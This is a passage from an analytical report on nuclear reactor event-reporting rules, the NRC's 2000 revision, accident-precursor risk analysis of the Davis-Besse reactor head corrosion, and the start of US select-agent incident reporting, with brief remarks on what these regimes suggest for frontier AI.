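If the mechanics cannot get a new pump in time, the plant has to shut down. The licensee must call within four hours of beginning to reduce power for that reason, and must send a written report if the plant reaches the first shutdown condition in its specifications. If the licensee begins the shutdown on the first day because it does not expect to finish the repair by the third, the specifications are still considered to have required the shutdown, and the licensee must still call.

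In the second case, the mechanics find damaged bearings in generator A and trace the damage to the wrong oil. They check generator B, which passed its last test, and find the same oil and similar damage. Engineers conclude that they could not rely on either generator for a long run and declare both inoperable. The NRC staff give a similar example, in which both generators at a plant had damaged bearings. The event was reportable because there was "reasonable doubt" that the generators would have completed an extended run under load.

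The condition could have prevented the removal of residual heat, so the licensee must call within eight hours and send a written report. The exemption for redundant equipment does not apply, because B was not operable. The shared oil also meets the common-cause criterion. If maintenance records show that both generators were inoperable for longer than two hours plus the time allowed for shutdown, the plant also operated in a prohibited condition. A single written report can cover all three criteria.

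In the third case, both generators had the wrong oil in them for four months. A crew replaced it at a routine oil change and repaired some worn bearings, but did not link the wear to the oil. A year later, an engineer going through purchase records realised what had happened. By then, both generators were sound.

The licensee must send a written report within 60 days of discovering this condition, because it meets the same three criteria as before and existed within the previous three years. The licensee does not have to call the NRC about a lost safety function, since the function was available when the engineer found the problem. If she had found it four years after the oil change, the licensee would not have to report it under either rule, although the NRC encourages voluntary reports. The three-year limit doesn't exclude a fault that still exists, so the condition would be reportable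 if the oil had been in the engines for ten years and was still there.

In the third case, the licensee might still have to call, because the duty to call about a seriously degraded or unanalysed condition covers the past three years even if the condition has ended. The call would be due within eight hours if the loss of both generators, which ended a year earlier, also counted as an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety, the least precise criterion in the rules.

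### Degraded and unanalysed conditions

A plant is technically in an unanalysed condition whenever two pieces of safety equipment, even unrelated ones, are out of service in a combination that no one has studied. The NRC said in 1983 that it wanted reports of such cases only if the components had related functions or the condition significantly compromised safety. Licensees have to decide whether a problem meets this criterion, and they have often retracted reports made under it.

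The NRC staff's 2024 supplement replaced the part of the 2013 guidelines on this criterion. One of its examples of a reportable condition is the loss of several components with related functions, possibly in different systems, if the loss could prevent a safety function. Two generators with the wrong oil fit that description quite well, so on a cautious reading the licensee should call in the third case.

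In other examples, pockets of gas or vapour in a cooling system are reportable if they could impede heat removal from the core, unless engineers have already analysed them and found them insignificant. A pocket in an instrument line is reportable if it could cause a false reading that misleads operators about the state of the plant. Missing fire barriers are reportable if a single fire could reach both sets of safe-shutdown equipment. The licensee need not report missing fireproof wrapping on one set if the other is in a different fire area with the required separation.

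Under the supplement, whether damage to a physical barrier is reportable depends partly on how far it exceeds what engineers expected. Engineers at one plant projected that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had failed, but inspectors later found about 300 rods with holes, spread across 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from earlier repairs had rubbed through the cladding. Most of the holes were pinhole-sized, but the failures were so widespread that the event was reportable. Plants do not have to report ordinary wear that their maintenance programme already accepts.

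The supplement also changes when the reporting clock starts. If nobody can readily tell how serious a degraded or unanalysed condition is, discovery now means the moment an evaluation finds that the condition exists, instead of the day a technician sees the problem. If a first analysis clears the equipment and a later one does not, the clock starts with the later one.

One case in both the 2013 guidelines and the 2024 supplement involves a plant where tests on used fuel confirmed four leaking assemblies and suggested 12 more. The licensee telephoned the NRC because the damage seemed widespread, then retracted its report when further tests cleared the 12. The call and the retraction were both proper under the 2013 guidelines. Under the 2024 supplement, the licensee would not have had to call, because the evaluation was incomplete when the first results came in.

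This avoids unnecessary calls, but the NRC may hear about a real problem only after the licensee has finished studying it. The supplement calls for evaluations at a pace that matches the potential safety significance, but it sets no limit in days. Part 21 at least requires an interim report if an evaluation takes more than 60 days. The 2013 guidelines also reminded licensees, in their section on this criterion, that Commission policy was to report when in doubt, but the supplement omits that reminder.

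One example may have become narrower as well. Many safety systems must meet a single-failure criterion, meaning they must still work if any one component fails. The 2013 guidelines called for a report if a licensee discovered that such a system did not meet the criterion. The 2024 supplement refers instead to the discovery that the system "would have failed to meet its safety function". A licensee could argue that a system that still works but lacks the required backup no longer calls for a report.

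### What the written report contains

The report opens with a short abstract, followed by a narrative of the event. The Code of Federal Regulations requires enough detail for readers who know how nuclear plants work, but do not know this one, to understand what happened. The licensee must give the state of the plant before the event, the times, the causes and how it discovered each failure. It must also identify the manufacturer and model of any component that failed, which lets operators of other plants check whether they have the same part. If a failure put a train of a safety system out of service, the licensee must estimate the time from discovering the failure to restoring the train.

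Reports need to explain human error as well as equipment failure. In 1983 the NRC asked for a description of the event from the operator's point of view, including what the operator "perceived, understood, or misunderstood". At Davis-Besse, such a report would have had to explain why a rising water level led trained operators to interfere with the emergency pumps. That explanation would have been more useful to other plants than the fact that a valve had stuck.

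The licensee must then assess the safety consequences, including which other equipment could have done the same job. The NRC said in 1983 that this assessment should cover worse conditions if they were reasonable and credible. Its example was an event at 15 per cent power that could equally have happened at full power with much more serious results. The Davis-Besse event happened at 9 per cent power. The NRC can also use the reports to calculate how close a plant came to core damage, but the rule does not require the licensee to quantify this.

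The report must describe the corrective actions the licensee plans and name someone who can answer questions. It must also mention similar events the licensee knows of, but only those "at the same plant". If this rule had applied in 1979, a report from Three Mile Island would not have had to mention Davis-Besse. The rule leaves it to the NRC, INPO and other readers to connect events at different plants. To make comparison easier, the NRC requires licensees to use standard names for systems and components. It kept this requirement in 1983 although many utilities objected that it would be a significant burden.

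## The 2000 revision that cut low-value nuclear reports

The 1984 rules required a licensee to report when its plant was "outside the design basis", however slightly. By 1998 the NRC believed this criterion produced too many reports of little value. It deleted the criterion in October 2000 as part of a wider revision of the rules for telephone and written reports, which took effect on 23 January 2001.

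### Panels that opened late

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (1998) was an advance notice, which invites comments before the agency drafts a rule. It described a dispute between NRC staff and a licensee over whether the licensee had to report that pressure-relief panels in a building containing safety systems would not open at the expected pressure. In the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes its design to the NRC, the licensee had said the panels would open at about 45 pounds per square foot, keeping the pressure below the building's design limit of 80. The panels turned out not to open at 45, but they would still open well below 80.

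The building could still protect the equipment inside, so the NRC had little to gain from a report. But the plant was outside its design basis if that basis included the figure of 45, and within it if only the limit of 80 counted. In its rulemaking plan that March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) had already acknowledged "some confusion and controversy" about what the criterion covered. Under the change it proposed in July, the licensee would have to report the panels only if they opened so late that the building might collapse and disable the systems inside.

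Such reports were common. *Regulations Violated at Nuclear Reactors Across Country* (1999), a press release from the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 500 cases of operation "outside design basis" between October 1996 and May 1999, at 102 of the country's 111 reactors. Vermont Yankee had the most reports, with 42, and Pilgrim in Massachusetts had 27. Public Citizen treated the cases as violations of safety regulations, and some sound serious. In a few, a single event could have stopped the systems that shut down the reactor or cool its fuel. But a relief panel that opened slightly late would also have counted as one case. The count also doesn't show that Vermont Yankee was the least safe plant, since its engineers may have checked more of its old design documents.

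The NRC expected fewer reports after the change, but its final notice gives no totals for before or after.

### What still caught the serious cases

Deleting the criterion did not exempt every departure from the design basis. Travers (1999), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, set out the staff's proposal to the Commission. A licensee would still have to report a departure if it

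- left a system unable to perform its safety function,
- put one train out of action for longer than the technical specifications allow,
- significantly affected plant safety,
- seriously degraded a principal barrier, or
- significantly degraded a component in a way that could affect similar components.

Only the last of these was a new criterion.

The final notice gives examples of design errors that remained reportable although nothing had failed. In one, an electrical panel on an emergency generator lacks the restraints it needs to withstand an earthquake. If this leaves reasonable doubt that the generator would work during and after the earthquake, its train has probably been inoperable for far longer than its specifications allow. In another, a plant found that independent circuit breakers needed after a loss of coolant were not qualified for the radiation they would then face. The licensee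 had to report this because a single cause had made all the breakers inoperable.

Travers knew the public might think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was giving up reports it needed. He said the staff had reviewed a sample of old reports and believed that no significant event would go unreported, but he did not give the sample's size. The commission's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) repeated the assurance to the press.

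In earlier drafts, the staff also removed the criterion for an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly compromised safety, reasoning that the other criteria would catch any event worth reporting. The Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed. The staff then identified significant events that the other criteria would have missed, and kept this one. Both groups had been wrong about its redundancy, so the claim that the design-basis criterion was redundant should have had a better-documented check than a sample of unstated size.

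The NRC used the same argument to delete the requirement to report a condition that the plant's procedures did not cover. The final notice includes no objections from commenters to that deletion.

### The component criterion that industry opposed

The 1999 proposal would have required a written report if a component's ability to perform its safety function was "significantly degraded" and the same problem could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant. The NRC wanted to keep receiving reports of design problems that might be widespread. The proposal defined "significantly degraded" only by examples.

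Most commenters strongly objected. They argued that the existing criteria already covered significant events and that people would interpret the new wording very differently. They also said that plants would have to screen every single-component failure and that many of the reports would concern trivial events, which was the problem the NRC had set out to solve.

The final rule replaced this with a criterion for events in which a single cause could have prevented trains in different systems from performing their safety functions. The new criterion covers events that the other criteria could miss. At one plant, two containment isolation valves, which close pipes leading out of the containment building, failed a test. The small valves that controlled their air supply had the wrong air gaps. The criterion for independent trains did not apply because both isolation valves were powered by the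 same electrical division. The valves also belonged to different systems, so neither system had necessarily lost its safety function. Under the new criterion, the licensee would have to report the failures if the wrong gaps had a single cause, such as a design error.

But the final criterion is also narrower than the one it replaced. In another of the NRC's examples, a licensee found a valve stem cracked three-quarters of the way through because its material was unsuitable. A similar valve in a different system had a stem of the same material and worked in similar conditions. Under the 1999 wording, the licensee would probably have had to report as soon as it understood the first crack. Under the final wording, it must first judge whether the second valve could reasonably have been expected to fail too. That depends on how badly the second stem had cracked and whether routine maintenance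 would have caught the cracking in time. The first valve may be reportable anyway if its train was out of action for too long. If it isn't reportable, the operators of another plant with the same stems may not hear about the problem.

In a second paper to the Commission under the same title, Travers (2000) argued that the new wording was clear enough because licensees had used the phrase "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" for years. He also expected the remaining reports to relate more directly to safety.

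### Longer deadlines

The 1999 proposal would have given licensees eight hours to phone in every report except those about emergencies and deliberate departures from the technical specifications. Most commenters liked its simplicity, but North Carolina objected. The state said its radiation-protection staff, who advise its decision-makers in an emergency, can struggle to get information from a plant during an incident unless the NRC's rules require prompt reporting. It asked the NRC to keep the four-hour limit for four kinds of event: releases to air, releases to water, the transport of a contaminated person to hospital, and anything that led to a news release or a notice to another agency.

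| Event | Old limit | 1999 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Trip of a reactor that is sustaining a chain reaction | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
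| Seriously degraded barrier, found while the plant is running | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Contaminated person taken to an offsite medical facility | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Release above the 20-times threshold | 4 hours | 8 hours | No call under this criterion |
| Written report | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |

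North Carolina kept the four-hour limit only for events that led to a news release or a notice to another agency, though this covers any contamination incident that the plant announces. The NRC restored shorter limits for unplanned reactor disturbances for its own reasons. It might want to activate part of its response plan within hours of a reactor trip, but after finding a degraded barrier it would more likely start a special inspection within about a day. Each limit reflects how soon the NRC might act on the information.

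One commenter wanted the eight-hour calls limited to events that require the NRC to activate its emergency response organisation. The NRC refused because it sometimes activates that organisation for events that seem minor at the time of the call.

The advance notice had kept the deadline for written reports at 30 days, but the NRC extended it to 60 in response to industry comments. Utilities said they needed more time to find root causes, and that this would reduce the number of reports they had to amend. The NRC agreed, but warned that the extra time was no reason to fix problems more slowly.

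### Old faults and late tests

The 1999 proposal limited written reports of past events to events that occurred within three years of discovery, but only for two reporting criteria. Commenters asked the NRC to extend the limit to all the criteria and shorten it to two years, roughly one refuelling cycle. They said that searching older records took considerable effort for little safety benefit. The NRC applied the limit to all the criteria but kept it at three years, because it tracked plants' performance indicators over that period.

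A licensee that finds an unclear procedure may wonder whether it ever led the plant to operate in a prohibited condition. The NRC reasoned that if this was likely, the operators' experience or three years of records would make it reasonably apparent, and that searching all the earlier records to rule it out would not be worth the effort.

The NRC also stopped requiring reports of late equipment tests if the equipment then passed. In 1998 it had planned to exempt late tests only if there was "no systematic breakdown" in following the technical specifications. The final rule omits that condition and exempts an event that "consisted solely of a case of a late surveillance test". A plant that repeatedly tests equipment late could claim the exemption each time, although many late tests would suggest a management problem. The NRC expected licensees to record such violations in their corrective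 action programmes, which it can audit.

### A list of systems in place of a definition

The old rules required a report whenever an "engineered safety feature" started, but plants defined this term differently in their safety analysis reports. Several left out their emergency diesel generators, which are highly important to risk, and most included less important equipment, such as fuel building ventilation. The NRC replaced the term with a list of systems that included emergency generators at all plants.

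Most commenters opposed the list. They wanted each plant to report only the systems that its own safety analysis report designated as engineered safety features, which they said would be clear and simple. The industry therefore preferred a document-based trigger in this case, although it supported deleting the design-basis trigger. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted a separate list for each plant, based on that plant's risk. Utilities thought this would cost too much, and the NRC postponed the idea until it had settled methods for drawing up such lists.

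The NRC also kept the requirement to report "invalid" starts of safety systems, such as those caused by an electrical fault, because it used the reports to estimate equipment reliability. Some commenters feared that these reports would exaggerate the danger to the public. The NRC replied that plants had been making them since 1984 and that it had seen no public alarm. Another commenter warned that the requirement gave plants an incentive to disable safety systems during maintenance to prevent accidental starts. The NRC thought that letting plants report by telephone instead of in writing would weaken this incentive.

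### Who commented, and what the change saved

The advance notice drew 21 letters, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal of July 1999. Sixteen came from licensees, two from organisations of utilities, two from states and one from a public-interest group. The proposal drew 27 letters, 24 from licensees, two from organisations of utilities and one from a state agency, but none from a public-interest group. The NRC had asked for examples of reports whose loss would affect its oversight of plants, and it received none. The lack of examples was weak evidence that no such reports existed, since nearly all the letters came from the companies that would have fewer reports to write.

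Public Citizen published its count during the comment period to criticize the NRC's lenient enforcement of the design-basis rules, not the reporting proposal, but its argument applies to both. It said that when a reactor operates outside its design basis, neither the utility nor the NRC can determine whether it poses an undue risk. The more often this happens, the less certain anyone can be that the safety systems will work as designed. The argument is more persuasive for many departures than for one, because engineers can show that a single late panel is harmless, but repeated discrepancies give them less reason to trust the analyses they have not yet checked. When the NRC deleted the criterion, it gave up a rough public measure of how well plants matched their documents.

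The NRC estimated that the two rules had required about 700 hours of work a year per reactor. It expected the amendments to save 132 hours a year, or about 19 per cent, after a one-time effort of about 200 hours per reactor. A plant would recover that time in roughly 18 months. One commenter doubted that the amendments would save any time, because telephone calls take little time compared with written reports. The NRC replied that the number of written reports would not rise. It had prepared its analysis for the 1999 proposal and did not revise it for the final rule, so the estimated saving is for slightly different requirements.

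The NRC expected smaller savings for itself. In 1999 Travers expected the agency to need about one and a half fewer full-time staff to review reports. A year later he expected no meaningful saving.

### A plain trigger or a significant one

An engineer can often apply a trigger based on a document by comparing two figures, without working out what would happen in an accident, and a manager who would rather not report has little room to argue. With the relief panels, however, the comparison led to a report, or at least a dispute, about a building that was safe, and the two sides still could not agree on which figure counted.

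A trigger based on significance would filter out the panels, but the licensee has to judge what is significant. Commenters complained in both 1998 and 1999 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not defined "significant" or "seriously". The NRC answered that examples defined the terms well enough, and it put many of them in *Event Reporting Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, issued with the rule. One commenter wanted a rule that people could understand without more than 100 pages of guidance. The NRC said no rule could be precise enough for every situation. Examples are easier to change than a rule. The NRC added the single-failure example in 2000, and the 2024 supplement arguably narrowed it without any amendment to the rule.

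The licensee also has a stake in the judgement, because deciding that a fault is significant may lower the plant's score on an NRC performance indicator that counts reported losses of safety functions. Utilities complained that reports about systems with only one train would make their plants look worse than they were. The NRC's policy was that a licensee in doubt should report. The agency also planned to treat a late call more severely if the delay substantially affected the NRC's response. Both measures help mainly when the licensee already suspects that the matter is reportable.

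The NRC's better solution was to make some of the judgements itself in advance. For the list of systems, the NRC decided which ones mattered, so plants only have to notice that one has started. Similarly, the technical specifications set limits for equipment that the NRC has already decided must work, so a breach is more likely to matter than a departure from some figure in the safety analysis report. Even so, the NRC had to exempt administrative breaches and late tests. This approach also requires a regulator that knows the technology well enough to write the list, and frontier AI may not yet have anything like a design basis to derive one from.

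A reporting requirement doesn't work if nobody looks for the fault. Public Citizen attributed the closure of three reactors (Haddam Neck, Maine Yankee and Millstone Unit 1) partly to design-basis problems. It said that the utilities had not identified these themselves, and that the problems came to light only after events or whistleblowers' allegations prompted NRC inspections. The old criterion, which covered such problems, was in force at the time.

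## Measuring how close an event came: precursor analysis and Davis-Besse

After receiving a licensee's written report, NRC analysts can measure the significance of the event or condition by calculating how likely it made damage to the reactor core. They call it a precursor if the probability passes a set threshold. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole in the reactor's lid. The case shows how the calculation works and what reporting rules can miss.

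### From a report to a probability

The NRC has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page, staff screen every licensee event report against qualitative criteria and study the rest. If NRC inspectors have already estimated the risk from a degraded condition to decide how seriously to treat a licensee's failing, the programme normally adopts their estimate. Analysts make their own calculation if something actually disturbed the plant, if several faults overlapped in time, or if inspectors found no failing to evaluate.

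The analysts use a computer model of the particular plant. It starts from events that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of grid power or a broken pipe, each with an estimated yearly frequency. For each event, the model sets out which safety systems must then work and how likely each is to fail. Together these give the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents a year. To study a reported fault, an analyst sets the failed equipment to "true", which makes its failure certain, and runs the model again with everything else at its usual chance of failing. Frontier AI has no comparable model.

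For an event, such as a loss of grid power, the result is a conditional core damage probability. This is the chance of core damage given that the event happened and that certain equipment was out of action. For a condition, in which equipment was unavailable but nothing disturbed the plant, the result is the increase in core damage probability over the time the fault lasted. When the numbers are small, this is roughly:

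increase = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × duration in years

In an invented example, a plant's core damage frequency is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, and a failed generator raises it to 12 in 100,000 a year for 30 days. Multiplying the rise of 10 in 100,000 a year by 30/365 gives an increase in core damage probability of about 8 in a million. The increase would have been less than 1 in a million if technicians had found the fault after three days, and 1 in 10,000 if they had found it after a year.

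The table shows how the programme classifies the results and the colours that inspectors use for the same ranges.

| Probability | Inspection colour | Programme's label |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Green | Not a precursor |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | White | Precursor |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Red | Important precursor |
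| 1 in 1,000 or more | Red | Significant precursor |

The generator in the example is therefore a white precursor.

For events, the lowest threshold can be higher than 1 in a million, because an event must at least match the risk that the plant would face if it permanently lost both its feedwater and its condenser with all its safety equipment intact. This rule excludes most ordinary reactor trips, but it also makes the threshold differ between plants. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant that tripped the reactor and cut grid power to one set of safety equipment. The fire was not a precursor because its calculated probability was 6 in a million and Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas in the same year was a precursor, although its calculated probability was only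 4 in a million.

A reportable loss of a safety function can also carry very little risk. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant mistakenly closed a valve in one train of the system that removes residual heat, while the other train was out of service for maintenance. Neither train was available for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve. The licensee filed an event report, and inspectors rated the mistake green, meaning very low safety significance.

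### The hole in the reactor head

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel, called the head, was made of carbon steel about six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it and connected the control rods to the machinery that moved them. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel. If a nozzle cracked, the water could leak onto the head. The NRC's 2008 brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the industry and the agency considered this danger in 1993 but thought extensive corrosion unlikely because someone would notice the leak first.

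In August 2001, after reports of cracked nozzles at other plants, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify a delay. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed with the company on a mid-February shutdown. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, later argued that the inspection had vindicated NRC staff whose safety concerns the agency had overruled.

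The plant shut down on 16 February, and inspectors working for the company found three nozzles with cracks through the wall. On 6 March a crew repairing one of them noticed that their equipment was behaving oddly. As they removed it, the nozzle tipped over, although the surrounding steel should have held it in place. The next day, after clearing boric acid off the head, they found a cavity the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the carbon steel and left only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, over an area of roughly 16.5 square inches. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and GAO noted that it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

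The lining held, and nothing harmful reached the public. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and depended on its emergency systems. GAO concluded that if those systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material.

The company reported the cavity quickly. The NRC recorded in a letter to the plant that plant staff had provided information about it between 6 and 10 March. The agency sent a special inspection team on 12 March and wrote the next day that the plant could not restart without its approval. The company dated its written event report 29 April, 53 days after finding the cavity and within the 60-day limit. The event was also clearly reportable under the rules, because a hole in the boundary that holds the reactor coolant is a seriously degraded barrier.

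### Three faults together

While the plant was shut down, the company found two more faults. After a large leak, the emergency pumps would first draw water from a tank and then reuse the spilled water, which collects in a sump. Debris and unsuitable paint inside the containment building could have blocked the sump's screen, and debris that got past the screen could have wrecked the high-pressure injection pumps. The pump fault and the unsuitable paint had been there since the plant started up.

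The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined all three faults over the year before the discovery. The head had not failed, so analysts had to estimate how likely it was to fail. They asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier, simulated many ways it could have grown, and counted the cases in which the lining burst. This raised the estimated chance of a large loss of coolant from 5 in a million a year to 3 in 100. They treated the high-pressure pumps as certain to fail when drawing on the sump after a small or medium leak, because tests had shown that a little fibre in the water would stop them.

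For a large leak, the analysts gave the sump a 0.2 probability of failing and assumed a 0.8 probability that cooling would not then recover. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.2 and 0.8 gives about 0.005. This sequence accounts for most of the total increase in core damage probability, which was 0.006, large enough to make the condition a significant precursor.

Inspectors had assessed the faults separately, rating the head red, the sump yellow and the pumps white. On the analysts' best estimate for the cavity, the head alone raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 10,000, while the sump debris and the pump fault each added only a few in a million. The combined figure is about ten times the figure for the head alone, partly because the cavity made a leak much more likely and the other faults made a leak more likely to damage the core. The analysts had also adopted a higher estimate of how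 often even a clean sump would fail, which explains some of the difference. Still, someone who read the company's three event reports one at a time could easily have underestimated the danger.

### Signs that people saw

The company believed that the nozzle had been leaking for six to eight years. During that time, boric acid and corrosion products clogged the filters of radiation monitors. Staff had to clean the containment air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years without needing to clean them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The deposits were reddish-brown, and staff thought the coolers themselves were rusting. FirstEnergy later said that people had recognised each of these problems but not what they meant together.

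The NRC's resident inspector was also shown rust and boric acid on the reactor head during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. GAO found that inspectors did not realise how serious such deposits could be and did not fully communicate what they had seen. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections. A duty to report unexplained deposits might therefore have changed little.

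FirstEnergy also misdescribed its earlier inspections. In late 2001 it sent the NRC five letters arguing that these inspections had been good enough for the plant to keep running. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the agency. Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor, alleging that they had claimed inspections of parts of the head that nobody could have inspected and had reported unfinished corrosion checks as complete. These charges were unproven when the department announced them.

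The company agreed to pay $28 million in exchange for deferred prosecution. The department said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported that this was in addition to a $5.45 million civil penalty from April 2005, and that the company could not legally pass either on to its customers. The NRC (2006) called the earlier penalty the largest in its history and said it was for violations connected with the damage and for deliberately inaccurate information. The plant had also been shut for two years, until March 2004.

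Davis-Besse is weak evidence that event reporting finds hidden dangers. For years nobody looked properly at the place where the steel was dissolving, so no duty to report the cavity arose. In *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein (2002) presented the company's conclusion that inadequate inspection of the head had prevented early detection. The cavity was found because cracks at other plants had led the NRC to demand inspections. The NRC's main remedy was also to require inspections, and it ordered plants with vulnerable heads to examine the surface for leaks and test the nozzles for cracks before they leaked.

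The NRC would probably have acted if it had been given accurate information. It said in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that it would have required a shutdown if it had known the state of the head, because the plant had lost its designed safety margin. It would not have needed a risk calculation to decide that.

### Seventy-four precursors in ten years

The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. In the report for the previous year, Hunter counted 165 licensee event reports issued in 2024. Screening removed 141 of them, and analysis of the other 24 identified nine precursors. A tenth precursor, the failure of a generator at Waterford in a 24-hour test, had no event report and was counted because of an inspection finding. Six of the ten involved an emergency diesel generator or its supporting equipment.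 At Catawba, a fault in the ventilation of a generator room had lasted 274 days.

Hunter counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The overall rate showed no statistically significant trend, although the rate for boiling-water reactors fell. Only two of the 74 reached 1 in 10,000, and both were losses of grid power. Together they made up about 65 per cent of the total calculated risk. Significant precursors feed into an annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. LaFlamme records that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met that report's criteria in fiscal year 2025.

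Hunter takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. But with about seven precursors a year, a real increase could be hard to tell from chance. Generator failures produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the record set in 1990–1992, yet their ten-year trend was not statistically significant either. The count also depends on what licensees find and report, and the number of event reports is close to a historic low.

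### Gaps, uncertainty and delay

Rerunning the model repeats any mistake in the original. Before the Davis-Besse analysis, the NRC's models of all pressurised-water reactors, the type used there, put the sump's chance of failing at 5 in 100,000, a figure from a 1989 study. An NRC study in 2002 estimated that debris blocking the sump raised the core damage frequency of such plants by a factor of about 100 on average. The Davis-Besse analysts acknowledged that the old sump figures might be too optimistic and replaced them in their calculation.

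The model also leaves out faults that nobody knows about. In late 2001 the NRC was mainly worried that a cracked nozzle might break off. Analysts later calculated the risk from that alone at about 5 in 100,000 over a year. Their figure for the plant's actual condition was more than 100 times higher.

GAO criticised the separate risk estimate that the NRC had used in 2001 to let the plant keep running. GAO's consultants said the agency had not analysed the estimate's uncertainty, which they believed was large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. They also thought the estimate was too low, though it already exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted. The NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft did not give a balanced picture of the agency's actions. It rejected GAO's recommendations to develop guidance on shutdown decisions and better ways to spot safety problems early,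 but GAO stood by both.

The 2005 precursor analysis had no full uncertainty calculation either, because the methods for estimating leaks and sump failures did not allow one. The analysts varied their assumptions instead, and the realistic results ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. They argued that new information was unlikely to change the conclusions significantly. The range reasonably supports the "significant" label, since even the lowest result is above 1 in 1,000, but the figure of 6 in 1,000 is much less certain.

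The analysis was also slow. The NRC dated it 31 January 2005, almost three years after the discovery and ten months after allowing the plant to restart. Results for simpler cases can also change late. After a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the programme first counted the failure as a precursor at both reactors, based on a preliminary inspection finding. The NRC then decided that the licensee's performance had not caused the failure, so the programme had no final risk evaluation to adopt. Its analysts had to make their own calculation, which confirmed both precursors, and the result appeared in the next year's report. Such delays matter less in emergencies, which the NRC handles through telephone calls and inspections, than for other plants that may have the same fault.

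## Select-agent rules on theft, loss and release

A laboratory must report if a select agent (a listed pathogen or toxin) is stolen or goes missing, gets past its containment equipment, or may have reached a worker, even if nobody falls ill. These reporting rules do not depend on a risk calculation like the one for Davis-Besse.

### From shipments to possession

In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order from a culture collection. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of especially dangerous pathogens. The department's rule took effect in 1997 and required laboratories to register if they shipped or received listed agents, but not if they only stored them.

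Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001. The following year, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which extended federal control to the possession and use of select agents. CDC regulates agents that threaten people, APHIS regulates those that threaten animals or plants, and the two share "overlap" agents, such as anthrax, that threaten both people and animals. They issued interim rules in December 2002. APHIS received 36 written comments on its interim rule, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005), and final rules followed in March 2005. The current duties to report theft, loss and release are in three similar sections of the Code of Federal Regulations: 42 CFR 73.19 for human pathogens, 9 CFR 121.19 for animal pathogens and 7 CFR 331.19 for plant pathogens.

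The 2002 Act was mainly a response to terrorism. It required laboratories to report a release only if the agent had left the biocontainment area, but regulators also required them to report exposures of workers inside that area. A 2017 rule tightened the reporting of failures to kill or inactivate an agent. In 2022, Congress gave accidents more weight by adding the risks of "release, theft, or loss" to a provision that had previously named only terrorism, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

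### What a laboratory must report, and when

CDC and APHIS jointly enforce the rules as the Federal Select Agent Program. Its annual report for 2024 describes theft as unauthorised taking and loss as a failure to account for an agent. A release can happen entirely indoors, either when an agent gets past the primary barriers or through an occupational exposure. The regulations define occupational exposure as any reasonably anticipated contact through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes, a wound or the air, so a laboratory must report without waiting for a worker to develop symptoms or test positive. The plant rule omits occupational exposure, presumably because plant pathogens do not threaten workers' health.

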